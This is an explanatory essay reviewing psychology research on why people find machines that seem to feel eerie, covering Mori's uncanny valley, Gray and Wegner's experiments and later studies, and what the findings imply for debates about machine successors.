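# Unease at machines with humanlike minds, and what it says about machine successors

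## The uncanny valley, perceived minds and the question about machine successors

The uncanny valley of mind is the unease people feel at a machine because it seems to have a humanlike mind, whatever it looks like. The name comes from *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017), but the experiments began five years earlier. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, the psychologists Gray and Wegner (2012) told people about a computer that could feel hunger and fear, and the idea unnerved them.

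This matters to robot designers and to anyone who thinks about machine successors, meaning artificial beings that would take humanity's place. Some writers have proposed that such a succession could be acceptable or even good. If ordinary people recoil from a machine that feels, that might be a reason to reject those proposals, or it might only be the discomfort of a species that has long thought itself special. To weigh these two readings, it helps to know where the idea of an uncanny valley came from, what psychologists mean by a perceived mind, and what they measure when they report that a machine is eerie.

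### Mori's curve

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, published a short essay in an obscure Japanese journal. Hardly anyone noticed it for years, and an authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), appeared only four decades later. The essay describes a graph with how human a thing seems on the horizontal axis and the affinity people feel for it on the vertical axis. "Affinity" is a translation of *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that others have translated as familiarity, warmth or likability.

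An industrial robot sits near the origin because it has no face or legs and people feel almost nothing for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first hill, since children grow attached to such toys. The curve then plunges, and Mori's example at the bottom is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints that passes at a glance for a real one. Anyone who shakes it feels a cold, limp, boneless grip, and affinity turns negative. The bunraku puppet of traditional Japanese theatre is on the far slope. It is less realistic than the hand up close, but from a seat in the audience, its moving eyes and hands make the whole figure seem nearly human. A healthy person is at the top of that slope.

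Mori thought that movement made every slope of his curve steeper. People feel a little more affinity for an industrial robot once its gripper moves like a hand, but a prosthetic hand is more unsettling when it moves than when it lies still. At the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, engineers showed a robot with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, and its designer observed that its smile turned creepy when it ran at half speed. All these examples involve things a person sees or touches. Mori was advising people who build bodies to aim for the first peak of the curve rather than the second. He admitted that he had not thought deeply about why humans have this feeling, but guessed that it came from an instinct of self-preservation that guards against nearby dangers such as corpses.

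The essay contains no measurements, and the evidence gathered since is mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies on the uncanny valley and trust, and describes what a convincing demonstration needs. Under the strictest standard it discusses, researchers must show people at least five steps between artificial and human, collect separate ratings of how human each step seems, measure eeriness directly, and find a dip between the halfway point and the fully human end. Some studies meet this standard, but the review lists Gray and Wegner's among those that do not.

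That verdict is fair, and it applies to most designs that compare a feeling machine with an unfeeling one. With only two or three conditions, an experiment can show that unease rises when a machine seems to have a mind, but not that it falls again once the mind is perfectly humanlike. "Valley" in "uncanny valley of mind" is therefore a borrowed metaphor, and the experiments are best read as tests of the rise alone.

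Researchers also disagree about whether the two reactions are one phenomenon. Karl MacDorman, who translated Mori's essay, told Mesa (*The uncanny valley, explained*, 2023) that the response to a creepy animated baby is visceral and automatic, while unease at a chatbot involves deliberation and falls outside Mori's theory. The cognitive scientist Dawid Ratajczyk told Mesa that any artificial agent, whether robot or chatbot, can set off the same reaction. A year later, *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (Stein and MacDorman, 2024) described aversion to machines that "behave, think, or even feel too humanlike" as a new uncanny valley alongside the original. It seems safer to treat the two reactions separately, because an explanation of unease at a badly proportioned face may not explain unease at a sentence about a computer's feelings.

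### Experience and agency

In the newer valley, people react to a mind they perceive, which may or may not exist. Mind perception is the judgement that another being has mental capacities, and the standard account of it comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They presented 13 characters on a website, including an adult man and woman, a five-month-old infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, visitors answered a single question for all 78 possible pairs, such as which of the two characters was more able to feel pain. Visitors completed 2,399 surveys, most about one of 18 mental capacities and the rest about personal judgements, such as which character they liked more.

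Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two clusters. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and consciousness, formed experience, their term for the perceived capacity to feel and sense. The other seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought, formed agency, the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control.

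Adult humans scored highest on both experience and agency. The infant scored high in experience and low in agency, which Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) describes as having feelings without being accountable for actions. Summarising the finding in *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) write that people grant robots a medium amount of agency and no experience.

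The map is cruder than its fame suggests, because experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%. The statistical method also forces the two factors to be uncorrelated, so the common description of them as "independent" should not carry much weight. The ratings covered just thirteen characters, and Kismet was the only machine. The distinction is still useful because the two dimensions went with different moral judgements. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with its agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) than with its experience (0.22). Ratings of how painful it would be to harm a character correlated far more strongly with its experience (0.85) than with its agency (0.26).

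Liking correlated with both. Across the 13 characters, the more a being seemed able to feel, the more people tended to like it and want to save it from destruction. But the experiments on machines that seemed to feel found unease, and any explanation of the aversion has to account for this reversal.

### How researchers measure eeriness

Studies in this literature measure eeriness by asking people to rate their own feelings. In the simplest version, Gray and Wegner's, participants rate how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they feel, each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and the researchers average the three ratings into one score per person. In a typical experiment, participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of a vignette, a short written description that stands in for a real machine. One group reads that a computer can feel, another that it is merely powerful.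 The researchers then compare the groups' mean scores and call the difference statistically significant if it is larger than random assignment alone would usually produce.

Two groups can differ significantly in unease even when both feel little of it. If one group averages 2.4 and the other 1.6, the difference may be reliable although both averages fall below the middle of the scale, and reporting that the machine "disturbed people" would then overstate the result. To learn why the groups differ, researchers often collect further ratings and test whether these statistically account for the difference, a technique called mediation analysis. However, the added ratings are only correlated with the eeriness scores. Random assignment shows that the vignette caused the unease, but not which thought about the vignette caused it.

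*Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ho and MacDorman, 2017) introduced a longer questionnaire that many studies use. Participants rate a character on seven-point scales between opposed words, from −3 to +3. The pairs for eeriness include plain–weird, ordinary–supernatural and bland–uncanny. Ho and MacDorman wanted an eeriness score that didn't simply repeat how human or likable a character seemed, as scores on earlier scales did. They largely succeeded. Among 1,311 students who rated 12 robots, animated figures and real people, eeriness was almost unrelated to perceived humanness (a correlation of 0.04). They describe the feeling they wanted to measure as cold and eerie, associated with fear, anxiety and disgust but distinct from each of them.

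The HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025), part of a catalogue of questionnaires for research on humans and robots, passes the scale on nine of thirteen quality checks but faults it for an ambiguous definition and for having no validity test beyond correlations among its own parts. Several of the scale's word pairs also have "boring", "bland" or "predictable" at the low end, and one runs from predictable to thrilling, so a machine could score as somewhat eerie just because people find it exciting. Ho and MacDorman tested the scale on video clips, so applying it to a paragraph about an invisible computer is an extrapolation.

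Not all researchers use this scale or Gray and Wegner's. In *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, Ratajczyk (2025) includes warmth, pleasantness, likability, acceptance and comfort among the measures used in research on the uncanny valley. The choice of measure affects the results. When Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) pooled experiments on the uncanny valley, ratings of how threatening, likable, attractive, familiar or eerie a figure seemed gave the largest effects.

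### Three explanations

Gray and Wegner themselves favour the expectation-mismatch account. People assume that machines do not feel, so a machine that seems to feel is unsettling because it violates a deep-rooted expectation. If they are right, a human who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear should also be unnerving, even though such a person takes nothing away from humanity.

A second account, threat to human distinctiveness, comes from research on how groups of people treat one another. People like their group to be clearly different from neighbouring groups, and in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten argued that a robot too similar to humans blurs a boundary that human identity depends on. On this account, unlike its rivals, familiarity should bring little relief. If feeling is part of what makes humans special, a machine that feels remains a threat even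 when everybody expects it to feel and nobody mistakes it for a person.

According to the category violation account, a being disturbs people when it falls between "human" and "machine" and fits neither. Unease should then peak at the ambiguous middle and fade once people have a settled category for the being. Ho and MacDorman suggest that negative reactions persist at least until a new category forms and acquires a label. On this account, a fully humanlike mind could be easier to live with than a partly humanlike one, whereas under the distinctiveness account it would be the most disturbing case.

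If feeling machines had been common for fifty years, had their own name and could not be confused with people, expectation mismatch and category violation would both predict that the unease had gone. Threat to distinctiveness would predict that it had lasted, at least among people who still thought feeling should be unique to humans. That test isn't practical, and present-day evidence is harder to assign to one explanation. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw "robot" and "human" as mutually exclusive found androids eerier. Threat to distinctiveness and difficulty categorizing androids explain that result equally well.

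### Disliking, fearing and condemning

If people do recoil from machines that have feelings, whether that counts against letting such machines succeed humanity depends on what the recoil consists of. People tend to use the same name for at least three different attitudes.

A person who is uneasy about a machine may find it creepy, think it dangerous to themselves or to human society, or think it would be wrong to create it. These reactions can occur separately. Someone can find a hospital robot creepy but consider it harmless and acceptable to build, or be charmed by a companion chatbot they consider dangerous. A person who would feel only tenderness for a machine in pain may, for that reason, think that nobody should make one.

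Researchers have begun to measure some of these separately. Ferrari and colleagues asked about the damage robots might do to humans and their identity, and noted that nobody had shown how such worries relate to uncanny feelings. Müller and colleagues used one set of questions for blurred boundaries and another for damage, for instance to relations between people. Robots that seemed to have more of a mind also seemed more damaging, but their apparent minds did not explain why some kinds of robot blurred the human–machine boundary more than others. Their participants only saw pictures of robots, and in the first two studies they were about 115 students, most of them women, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason not to treat "people feel threatened" as a single finding.

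Opinion polling separates dislike from condemnation more clearly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey on AI, morality and sentience (the capacity for positive and negative experiences) that found overall public support for banning sentience-related technologies. Yet support for treating AI well went up when the questions specified that it was sentient. This pattern looks like the attitude of people who would rather a certain kind of being did not exist, but who would feel obliged to it if it did. Simple revulsion would not produce it. Support for a ban also doesn't reveal the motive, since people could favor one out of either fear of the machine or pity for it.

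The succession question belongs with the third attitude, since it asks what it would be right to bring about, but most of the experiments measure the first. Getting from "people find this eerie" to "this should not replace us" requires a further premise, that eeriness responds to something that would make a machine a bad successor. The 2007 ratings are a problem for that premise. The capacity that unnerves people in a machine is experience, which also makes them reluctant to harm a being. Machines that could plan and act but feel nothing would be less eerie successors, but by the same ratings people would find them the least painful to harm.

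## A computer that feels hunger and fear, and robots that feel

The claim that people are bothered more by a machine that feels than by one that plans comes from three short experiments by Gray and Wegner. The experiments test their expectation-mismatch account on, in turn, a robot whose face may suggest feelings, a computer without a face, and a man who feels nothing.

### Kaspar from the front and from behind

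Kaspar is a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire that has helped children with autism. The researchers recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each a twelve-second video of Kaspar moving around. One randomly chosen group saw its face, while the other saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts in view. Everyone then rated their own unease and how capable they thought the robot was of feeling pain, feeling fear, planning actions and exercising self-control.

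On the five-point scale, unease averaged 1.77 among people who saw Kaspar's face and 1.32 among the rest. The difference was reliable, though neither group was very unnerved. Seeing the face also raised ratings of experience from 1.30 to 1.71, but made no reliable difference to ratings of agency. People who rated Kaspar higher on experience also reported more unease, and in a mediation analysis, perceived experience accounted for part of the face's effect on unease.

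This is weak support for expectation mismatch. A face differs from a tangle of wires in many ways, and Gray and Wegner concede that this robot "may be somewhat unsettling to adults". If Kaspar's odd features made people uneasy while its eyes made them think of feelings, the two ratings would rise together without either causing the other. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching, so they could have unintentionally influenced the answers. Gray and Wegner also mention evidence of an uncanny valley in monkeys, which suggests that perceived minds do not cause every case.

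### The Delta-Cray supercomputer

The second experiment used written descriptions instead of a face. Forty-five people, 19 years old on average, read about an imaginary supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. In one version it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. In another it could act independently, plan ahead and control itself. In the third it could feel some form of "hunger, fear and other emotions". This time the experimenters did not know who had read which version.

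Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer and 1.36 for the planning computer, a difference that chance could easily produce. It averaged 3.27 for the feeling computer.

To compare this jump with the effect of Kaspar's face, it helps to divide each difference by the spread of the answers. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's mean (M). The usual effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation that pools both groups:

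d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

For Kaspar, the standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.57 pool to 0.695, so d = (1.77 − 1.32) / 0.695 ≈ 0.65. For the supercomputer, 0.61 and 0.24 pool to 0.464, so d = (3.27 − 1.22) / 0.464 ≈ 4.4. The table gives d, calculated the same way, for every condition, including those in the third experiment, on a man with missing capacities.

| Experiment | Condition | Mean unease (1–5) | SD | d from baseline |
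|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar on video | From behind | 1.32 | 0.57 | baseline |
| | Face visible | 1.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Supercomputer | Ordinary | 1.22 | 0.24 | baseline |
| | Has agency | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| | Has experience | 3.27 | 0.61 | 4.4 |
| Man | Normal | 1.88 | 0.67 | baseline |
| | Lacks agency | 1.98 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| | Lacks experience | 2.88 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

An effect of 0.65 is respectable for a psychology experiment. With an effect of 4.4, almost everyone who read about the computer with feelings was more uneasy than almost everyone who read about the ordinary one.

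### What 15 people per group can establish

The difference for the feeling computer is very unlikely to be luck, even though 45 people in three groups makes only about 15 per group. A rough 95% confidence interval around the d of 4.4 runs from about 3 to almost 6. The exact size is not very reliable, though, because the ordinary computer's scores sat at the very bottom of the scale. Their average was 1.22, so at least three-quarters of that group's answers must have been "not at all". Scores bunched that closely have a tiny standard deviation, and dividing the difference by it gives a huge d. In scale points, the difference is 2.05 out of a possible 4, which is still large.

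Small groups are a bigger problem for the finding about agency. If the planning computer really is 0.43 standard deviations more unnerving than the ordinary one, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. So the data show that agency disturbs people much less than experience does, but they can't rule out that it disturbs them somewhat.

The description of agency was somewhat weaker, raising ratings of the computer's agency by 2.1 points, whereas the description of feelings raised ratings of its experience by 3.5. Allowing for this difference changes little, because unease rose by about 0.6 points for each point of added experience and by less than 0.1 for each point of added agency.

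The choice of feelings is a bigger problem. Hunger and fear are both unpleasant. A hungry computer wants something it lacks, and a frightened one might defend itself. No participants read about a computer that felt contentment or affection, so the experiment can't show whether people were uneasy about a machine that feels or about one that suffers or has needs. Recruiting a thousand more people would not have helped, because each condition used only one description of an imaginary computer.

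Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare them. But someone who reads that a supercomputer feels hunger and fear, and is then asked three questions about feeling uneasy, unnerved and creeped out, can easily tell which answer would be interesting. None of the questions let people report that they were fascinated or felt sorry for the machine. Keeping the experimenters unaware of the conditions doesn't prevent this, since the hint is in the questionnaire. The high ratings of the computer's experience don't help much either, because they show that people had read the description, which mentioned fear, but not that they took the idea seriously.

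The planning computer partly eases this concern. It also belonged in science fiction, and its readers answered the same three questions, yet they reported almost no unease. If participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would have had to assume that feelings were supposed to be creepy and independent action was not, even though films have taught audiences to fear computers with their own plans at least as much. Guessing probably inflated the difference but is less likely to have created it.

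### A man who cannot feel

In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was "quite normal", unable to plan and make goals, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. They found the man without feelings the most unnerving, rating him 2.88, compared with 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 1.88 for the normal man. Gray and Wegner treat the man without feelings as the mirror image of the feeling computer. Comparing the two may help show what people are reacting to, which matters for judging machine successors.

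One of the published numbers is wrong. Gray and Wegner give an eta squared of 0.49, which would mean that the description a person read explained 49% of the variation in unease. But eta squared follows from the F value, the test statistic that they also report (6.50, with 2 and 41 degrees of freedom):

η² = (2 × 6.50) / (2 × 6.50 + 41) = 13 / 54 ≈ 0.24

The paper's other eta squared values match their F values. Since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49, the authors probably printed eta instead of eta squared. The effect is still there, but by this measure it is half as large as the paper states.

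The ratings of the normal man also cast some doubt on the answers. People who read that he was quite normal rated his capacity to feel pain and fear at only 3.68 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.73. For the spread to be that wide, several of the 15 or so people in the group must have rated him near the bottom of the scale. They may have misread the questions or answered carelessly, and in a group that small, a few careless answers can affect the results.

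The two abnormal men also differ in more than the capacity they lack. A man who cannot plan, or "do things a normal person can do", sounds ill or disabled, and many people would be ashamed to admit that he creeps them out. A man who cannot feel fear or pain sounds more like a psychopath, a comparison Gray and Wegner make themselves. So some of the unease about him could be a reaction to danger rather than to a broken expectation.

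### A survey at odds with the explanation

Gray and Wegner's explanation works only if people are more sure that machines can't feel than that machines can't plan or control themselves. Otherwise, a computer with self-control would surprise them as much as one that feels fear.

Alongside the second experiment, the researchers asked 28 people online how well words for experience, such as "hunger", and words for agency, such as "self-control", described typical humans and typical computers. Overall, humans scored 7.20 and computers 1.26 on an 11-point scale, and words for agency scored higher than words for experience. But the gap between humans and computers was no bigger for experience than for agency.

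Gray and Wegner treat this result as helpful because it rules out a less interesting explanation, that a feeling computer is unnerving only because words like "hunger" set humans apart from computers more than words like "self-control" do. But that explanation is very close to their own theory. If people find self-control as foreign to a computer as hunger, then giving a computer self-control should violate their expectations just as badly, yet it hardly bothered anyone. Gray and Wegner suggest that agency is less disturbing partly because people already know machines that have a good deal of it. Yet computers must have scored near the bottom for both kinds of word in the survey.

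The ratings in the main experiments show much the same pattern. The ordinary supercomputer scored 1.83 for agency and 1.03 for experience, while the normal man scored 4.14 and 3.68, leaving gaps of 2.3 and 2.65 points. These ratings come from different groups of people, one of which gave the odd answers just mentioned, but they show little sign that people see an especially large gap in feeling.

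Gray and Wegner address this problem by distinguishing what people say about the human mind from what they assume without reflection. When asked directly, people say agency is more characteristic of the human mind. But in an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people connect two ideas, they linked "human mind" more strongly with words for experience. That result would help, but it comes from unpublished data and concerns humans rather than machines. Otherwise, the main evidence for the hidden expectation is the unease it is meant to explain.

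None of this refutes expectation mismatch. A survey of 28 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and the 2007 study of 13 characters found that people grant robots some agency and almost no experience. But Gray and Wegner directly compared the two expectations only once, and they did not find the asymmetry they needed.

### Robots as tools, agents and experiencers

*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with vignettes about a new generation of robots. Some readers learned that the robot was a mere tool, others that it could plan ahead and control itself (agency), and others that it could feel (experience). Readers found the feeling robot eerier than the planning robot, and the planning robot eerier than the tool. A second experiment replicated the difference between the planning robot and the tool. The groups in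 the 2012 study were too small to establish that agency unsettles people, but these results show that it does, though less than experience.

In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) calculated the size of the effect from one of the four experiments, for robots with no particular job. The feeling robot was 1.08 standard deviations eerier than the tool. That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but it is also only a quarter the size of the effect for the supercomputer.

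A mind added less to a robot's eeriness when Appel and colleagues presented the robot as working in nursing. Expectation mismatch explains this well, since people expect a nurse to have feelings and may find feelings less out of place in a robot nurse. Threat to human distinctiveness explains it less well, because a robot that feels takes the same thing from humanity whatever its job, and people hardly think of nursing as mechanical. Giving the robot a gender did not alter the differences between tools, agents and experiencers. There was some evidence that the effect of a robot's mind varied with the reader's age, though not in a straight line.

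Nursing may also help because it gives the robot an obvious use. The psychologist Susanne Quadflieg and her coworkers had people rate robots and humans in various social situations. A lack of perceived usefulness was the best predictor of how eerie the robots seemed. Contrary to Gray and Wegner's findings, robots also tended to seem eerier the less they appeared to have a typical human mind, although this pattern was less consistent for robots than for humans. These results suggest that a feeling robot with no stated purpose may be unsettling both because it feels and because it seems useless, and vignettes that omit a job can't be used to separate the two effects.

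Grundke and colleagues repeated the comparison in two much larger experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on 391 German speakers and 617 Americans. The robot was called "Ellix". In one version it followed people's instructions and could not learn or make complex decisions. In the other it had self-control, morality and memory, and its developers were working to make it really feel hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. On the three questions from 2012, answered on a scale from 1 to 7, the German speakers rated their unease at 3.38 for the robot with a mind and 1.91 for the robot without one (d = 0.98). The Americans' ratings were 3.78 and 2.40 (d = 0.74).

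These results make it very unlikely that the basic finding was due to luck, but the effect was smaller than in the supercomputer study. Both differences were about a quarter of the scale, compared with half for the supercomputer, and even the robot with a mind scored below the midpoint of 4. Ellix was also given agency and experience together, so these experiments confirm that a robot with a rich mind is eerier than a tool but don't show how much of the difference is due to feeling.

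They do offer a small test of the distinctiveness account. The researchers expected a robot with a mind to be especially disturbing to people with strong monotheistic beliefs, who may see humanity as standing above the rest of creation. Such beliefs did not widen the difference between the two robots in either country, but there were few strong believers to test, since average religiosity was 2.03 out of 7 in the German sample and 2.87 in the American one. Attitudes to technology mattered more. A mind added 1.67 points of unease among Americans with little affinity for technology and 1.00 among those with a lot, who still found the thinking, feeling Ellix eerier.

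All of these studies, apart from Quadflieg's and the Kaspar video, asked people to react to a paragraph of text. No robot on the market can feel, and as Grundke and colleagues point out, a text is often the only way to vary a machine's supposed mental capacities. It also lets researchers separate reactions to a machine's mind from reactions to its odd skin and jerky movements. But readers have to imagine the rest of the machine, and the researchers never learn whether they pictured something friendly or menacing.

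Grundke's doctoral dissertation, *Head and Heart* (2023), concludes that such studies mostly established that the aversion "can, in principle, come about". In her own experiments, however, 559 and then 396 people watched videos of a human harming a robot, and the description of the robot's mind did not produce the aversion she had predicted, but the robot's apparent incompetence did. Karl MacDorman's later reanalysis also suggests that a machine's looks matter more than its perceived mind once people can see it.

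### Telling people that robots feel nothing

If people feel uneasy because they think a robot has feelings, persuading them that it has none should reduce their unease. *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots* (Yam, Bigman and Gray, 2021) tested this in three studies, the last with real robots at a hotel reception.

The first study was only correlational. After watching the old Kaspar video, 299 Americans rated their unease from 1 to 7. Unease was slightly lower among people who tended to deny full humanity to others, and slightly higher among those who tended to see minds in objects, who also thought Kaspar could feel more. The measure of dehumanization included the statement "Some people deserve to be treated like animals". People who agree with that may be harder to unsettle for reasons unrelated to robots.

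The tendency to see minds everywhere did not raise unease in Grundke and colleagues' vignette experiments, and there was a faint hint that it narrowed the difference between the two versions of Ellix. This is compatible with the Kaspar finding, because viewers of a silent video must decide for themselves whether Kaspar feels, and those who readily see minds will see more of a mind in it. A vignette tells every reader whether the machine feels, so a habit of imagining feeling machines may make the idea less strange.

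The second study was an experiment with 782 Americans. Before the video, half of them read a statement that robots cannot feel love, desire, pain or pleasure, are not conscious, and are merely "a collection of cold silicon circuits". The other half read nothing. Among people who saw Kaspar's face, the statement lowered average unease from 2.90 to 2.27, or about half a standard deviation. It made no reliable difference among people who saw a mechanical-looking Kaspar.

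Yam and colleagues then recruited 349 guests over four days at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan. A research assistant welcomed the guests and told half of them that robots cannot experience emotions. Guests then checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot receptionist. Those who met the humanoid rated their unease at 3.93 without the explanation and 3.14 with it. The lower rating was almost the same as the one for the non-humanoid robot, which the explanation did not change. Guests were just as satisfied with the service either way.

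The researchers admit that the statement was heavy-handed and that people may have felt pressed to answer in line with it. The result for the non-humanoid receptionist partly answers this concern. Its unease score of about 3.07 had plenty of room to fall, so guests who only wanted to please the researchers could have lowered it too, but they did not. This is a better safeguard against participants guessing the desired answer than anything in the 2012 experiments.

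It is less clear that the statement worked by removing perceived feelings. Without it, the humanoid Kaspar was about 1.1 points more unnerving than the mechanical robot, but higher ratings of experience accounted for only 0.14 points of that gap. In the hotel, they accounted for 0.40 points of a gap of about 0.9. The rest must come from something else, such as the robot's looks or perceived feelings that the questions did not capture. The hotel's statement also described the robots as a way to improve its operation, which reminded guests that the robots were useful. The paper allows that the statement may have made the robots easier to categorise.

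The relief therefore does little to decide among the three explanations. Hearing that a robot feels nothing restores the ordinary expectation about machines and makes it clear that the robot is one. It also reassures people worried about human distinctiveness that robots, in the words of the statement, "lack the most essential of human qualities".

Yam and colleagues defend the method by arguing that today's humanlike robots have no minds, so people lose nothing when they stop seeing minds in them. But the explanation also reduced guests' support for giving robots human rights, which averaged 2.03 out of 5 among those who had heard it and 3.11 among the others. If the robot receptionist could feel, the explanation would have been false, but it would still have put guests at ease and made them less inclined to protect the robot.

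## When people can see the machine

In most of the experiments so far, people read about a machine they never saw. Karl MacDorman considers this a serious flaw. A paragraph about a computer that feels hunger may be disturbing, but in his view it doesn't test Mori's idea, because it gives people nothing to look at.

### Adding a body to the description

In 2024 MacDorman combined earlier experiments in a meta-regression, which treats each experiment as a single data point and looks for features that go with larger or smaller effects. In its simplest form, a meta-regression on this question fits the equation

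effect = a + b × (machine shown)

where "machine shown" is 1 if participants saw a physical machine and 0 if they only read about one. Then a is the average effect on eeriness of saying that an unseen machine can feel, and a + b is the average effect for a machine in plain view. MacDorman found that the effect shrank when people saw a physical machine, which makes b negative. He also ran an experiment that humanized or dehumanized robots, to change how much of a mind people saw in them. He concluded that once people can see a machine, its looks matter more than its perceived mind.

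A meta-regression can't fully establish this, because nobody chose at random which of the earlier experiments would include a physical machine, and the experiments differ in other ways, such as how they describe the machine's feelings. A visible robot also gives people reasons to doubt what they have read. Someone who reads that an imaginary computer feels fear has nothing to check the description against, but someone who watches a robot move jerkily across a room can see how little it resembles a frightened animal. If the description doesn't convince people, its small effect is weak evidence of how they would react to a visible machine they believed could feel.

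A description can still change how people react to a robot they can see. At the hotel in Sasebo, guests were less uneasy about the humanoid receptionist after hearing that robots have no emotions. Yam and colleagues argue that a robot unnerves people when they think it can have humanlike emotions, whether they get that impression from its appearance, its actions or a description.

MacDorman's objection applies less to machines without bodies. A chatbot has no face for a vignette to leave out, and people can judge its mind only by what it writes, what it does and what others say about it. A vignette does leave out the conversation, which may be more or less convincing than a paragraph describing the chatbot. Many imagined machine successors would be software, and Mori's curve could be irrelevant to them while people's reactions to descriptions of their minds still matter.

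### How much looks matter

The best estimate of the effect of appearance comes from *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022), which kept 72 of the 468 studies it began with. On average, figures expected to fall into the valley drew worse reactions than the others by 1.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), measured as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Distorted faces had the largest effect, at 1.46, while images that blended an artificial face with a human one had an effect of 0.94.

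Looks and described minds have effects of similar size when researchers study them separately. In experiments by Appel, Grundke and their colleagues, described minds made robots 0.74 to 1.08 standard deviations eerier. The comparison is rough because researchers choose faces and write vignettes that they expect to be eerie.

Researchers know less about the far side of Mori's valley. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) pooled 49 studies that used a common set of rating scales, but too few included very humanlike robots to confirm or rule out the dip.

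Ratajczyk studied reactions outside the laboratory using 224,544 YouTube comments on 1,515 videos of 33 real robots. The more human a robot looked, the more negative the comments were and the more often they included words such as "creepy" and "scary". The relationship was roughly linear. A valley appeared only when he ranked the robots by facial features, such as eyes and a mouth, rather than by overall human likeness. The comments come from people who chose to watch and write. Robots with expressive faces may also seem to have more of a mind, so the study can't separate the effect of a robot's face from the effect of its apparent mind.

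### A game in a virtual café

To compare the effects of looks and minds fairly, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. Ratajczyk and three coworkers did so in *Matter Over Mind* (2026), in which 116 people in Poland played twenty questions in a virtual reality café. Some sat opposite a realistic human figure, and others sat opposite a humanoid robot whose only facial feature was a red light that flickered as it spoke. Within each group, some players believed that an AI controlled the character, and others believed that another participant did. In fact, a hidden experimenter, who didn't know which version each player had been given, chose from the same set of recorded lines for everyone.

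The researchers wanted the AI to seem capable of feeling. Players who expected an AI first read a mock newspaper article about systems that showed surprising empathy, and all players heard their opponent say things like "I'm glad I managed". Afterwards, the players rated how frightening, repulsive, strange and disturbing the character was.

Players found the robot slightly eerier than the human figure (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Whether they thought they were playing an AI or a person made no reliable difference (p = 0.337), and neither did the combination of appearance and mind. Ratajczyk takes this as evidence that appearance matters more than mind for eeriness and that Gray and Wegner's prediction was wrong.

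The numbers don't support so firm a ranking. With two groups of about equal size, the F values in the paper convert approximately to Cohen's d:

d ≈ 2√(F / df)

where df is the error degrees of freedom, here 112. For looks, F was 3.95, so d ≈ 0.38. For the type of mind, F was 0.93, so d ≈ 0.18. With 116 people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the two effects. One passed the threshold for significance and the other did not, but that doesn't mean they differ reliably from each other. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of mind extends to about 0.55. That counts against an effect as large as those in the vignette studies, but it leaves room for one half as large.

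The comparison also differs from the one in the vignettes. Gray and Wegner compared a computer that feels with one that doesn't, whereas these players met either a human or an AI that supposedly had emotional abilities. No group met an unfeeling AI. If people are uneasy about feelings in a machine because they don't expect them there, the empathetic AI should still have been eerier than the human, so the result is some evidence against expectation mismatch. But this depends on whether players believed that the AI could feel, and the final check covered only whether they thought their opponent was an AI or a human. Readers of an article about a system's empathy could also conclude that it was good at recognizing other people's emotions rather than that it had its own.

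Looks also had an unexpected effect. Kaspar was more unnerving when its humanlike face was visible, but in this experiment the character that looked less human was eerier. Ratajczyk suggests that players were uneasy because they couldn't read emotions on the robot's blank face. This is possible, but the experiment didn't measure how well they could read either character. No one was very disturbed, though. Players in every condition tended to find their opponent more likable than eerie, and many were enthusiastic about virtual reality.

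Players' beliefs about who controlled the character did affect how much they liked it. They preferred a robot when they thought an AI controlled it and a human figure when they thought a person did. The character's movements didn't depend on who was supposedly in control, yet players rated the realism of the human figure's behavior at −1.9 when they thought an AI controlled it and 0.1 when they thought a person did, on a scale from −8 to 8. These results fit expectation mismatch, except that the reaction was in liking rather than eeriness. The evidence is modest, since the researchers found no reliable differences in liking when they compared the four groups in pairs.

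Players' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, also rose more when the human figure spoke, and most of all when they thought a person was behind it. But that analysis treated about 600 reactions from 112 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Players' hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing a person, perhaps because competing with one is more exciting. Neither measure can distinguish unease from interest, so neither shows that the questionnaires missed a hidden aversion.

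### Robots that seem less eerie with feelings

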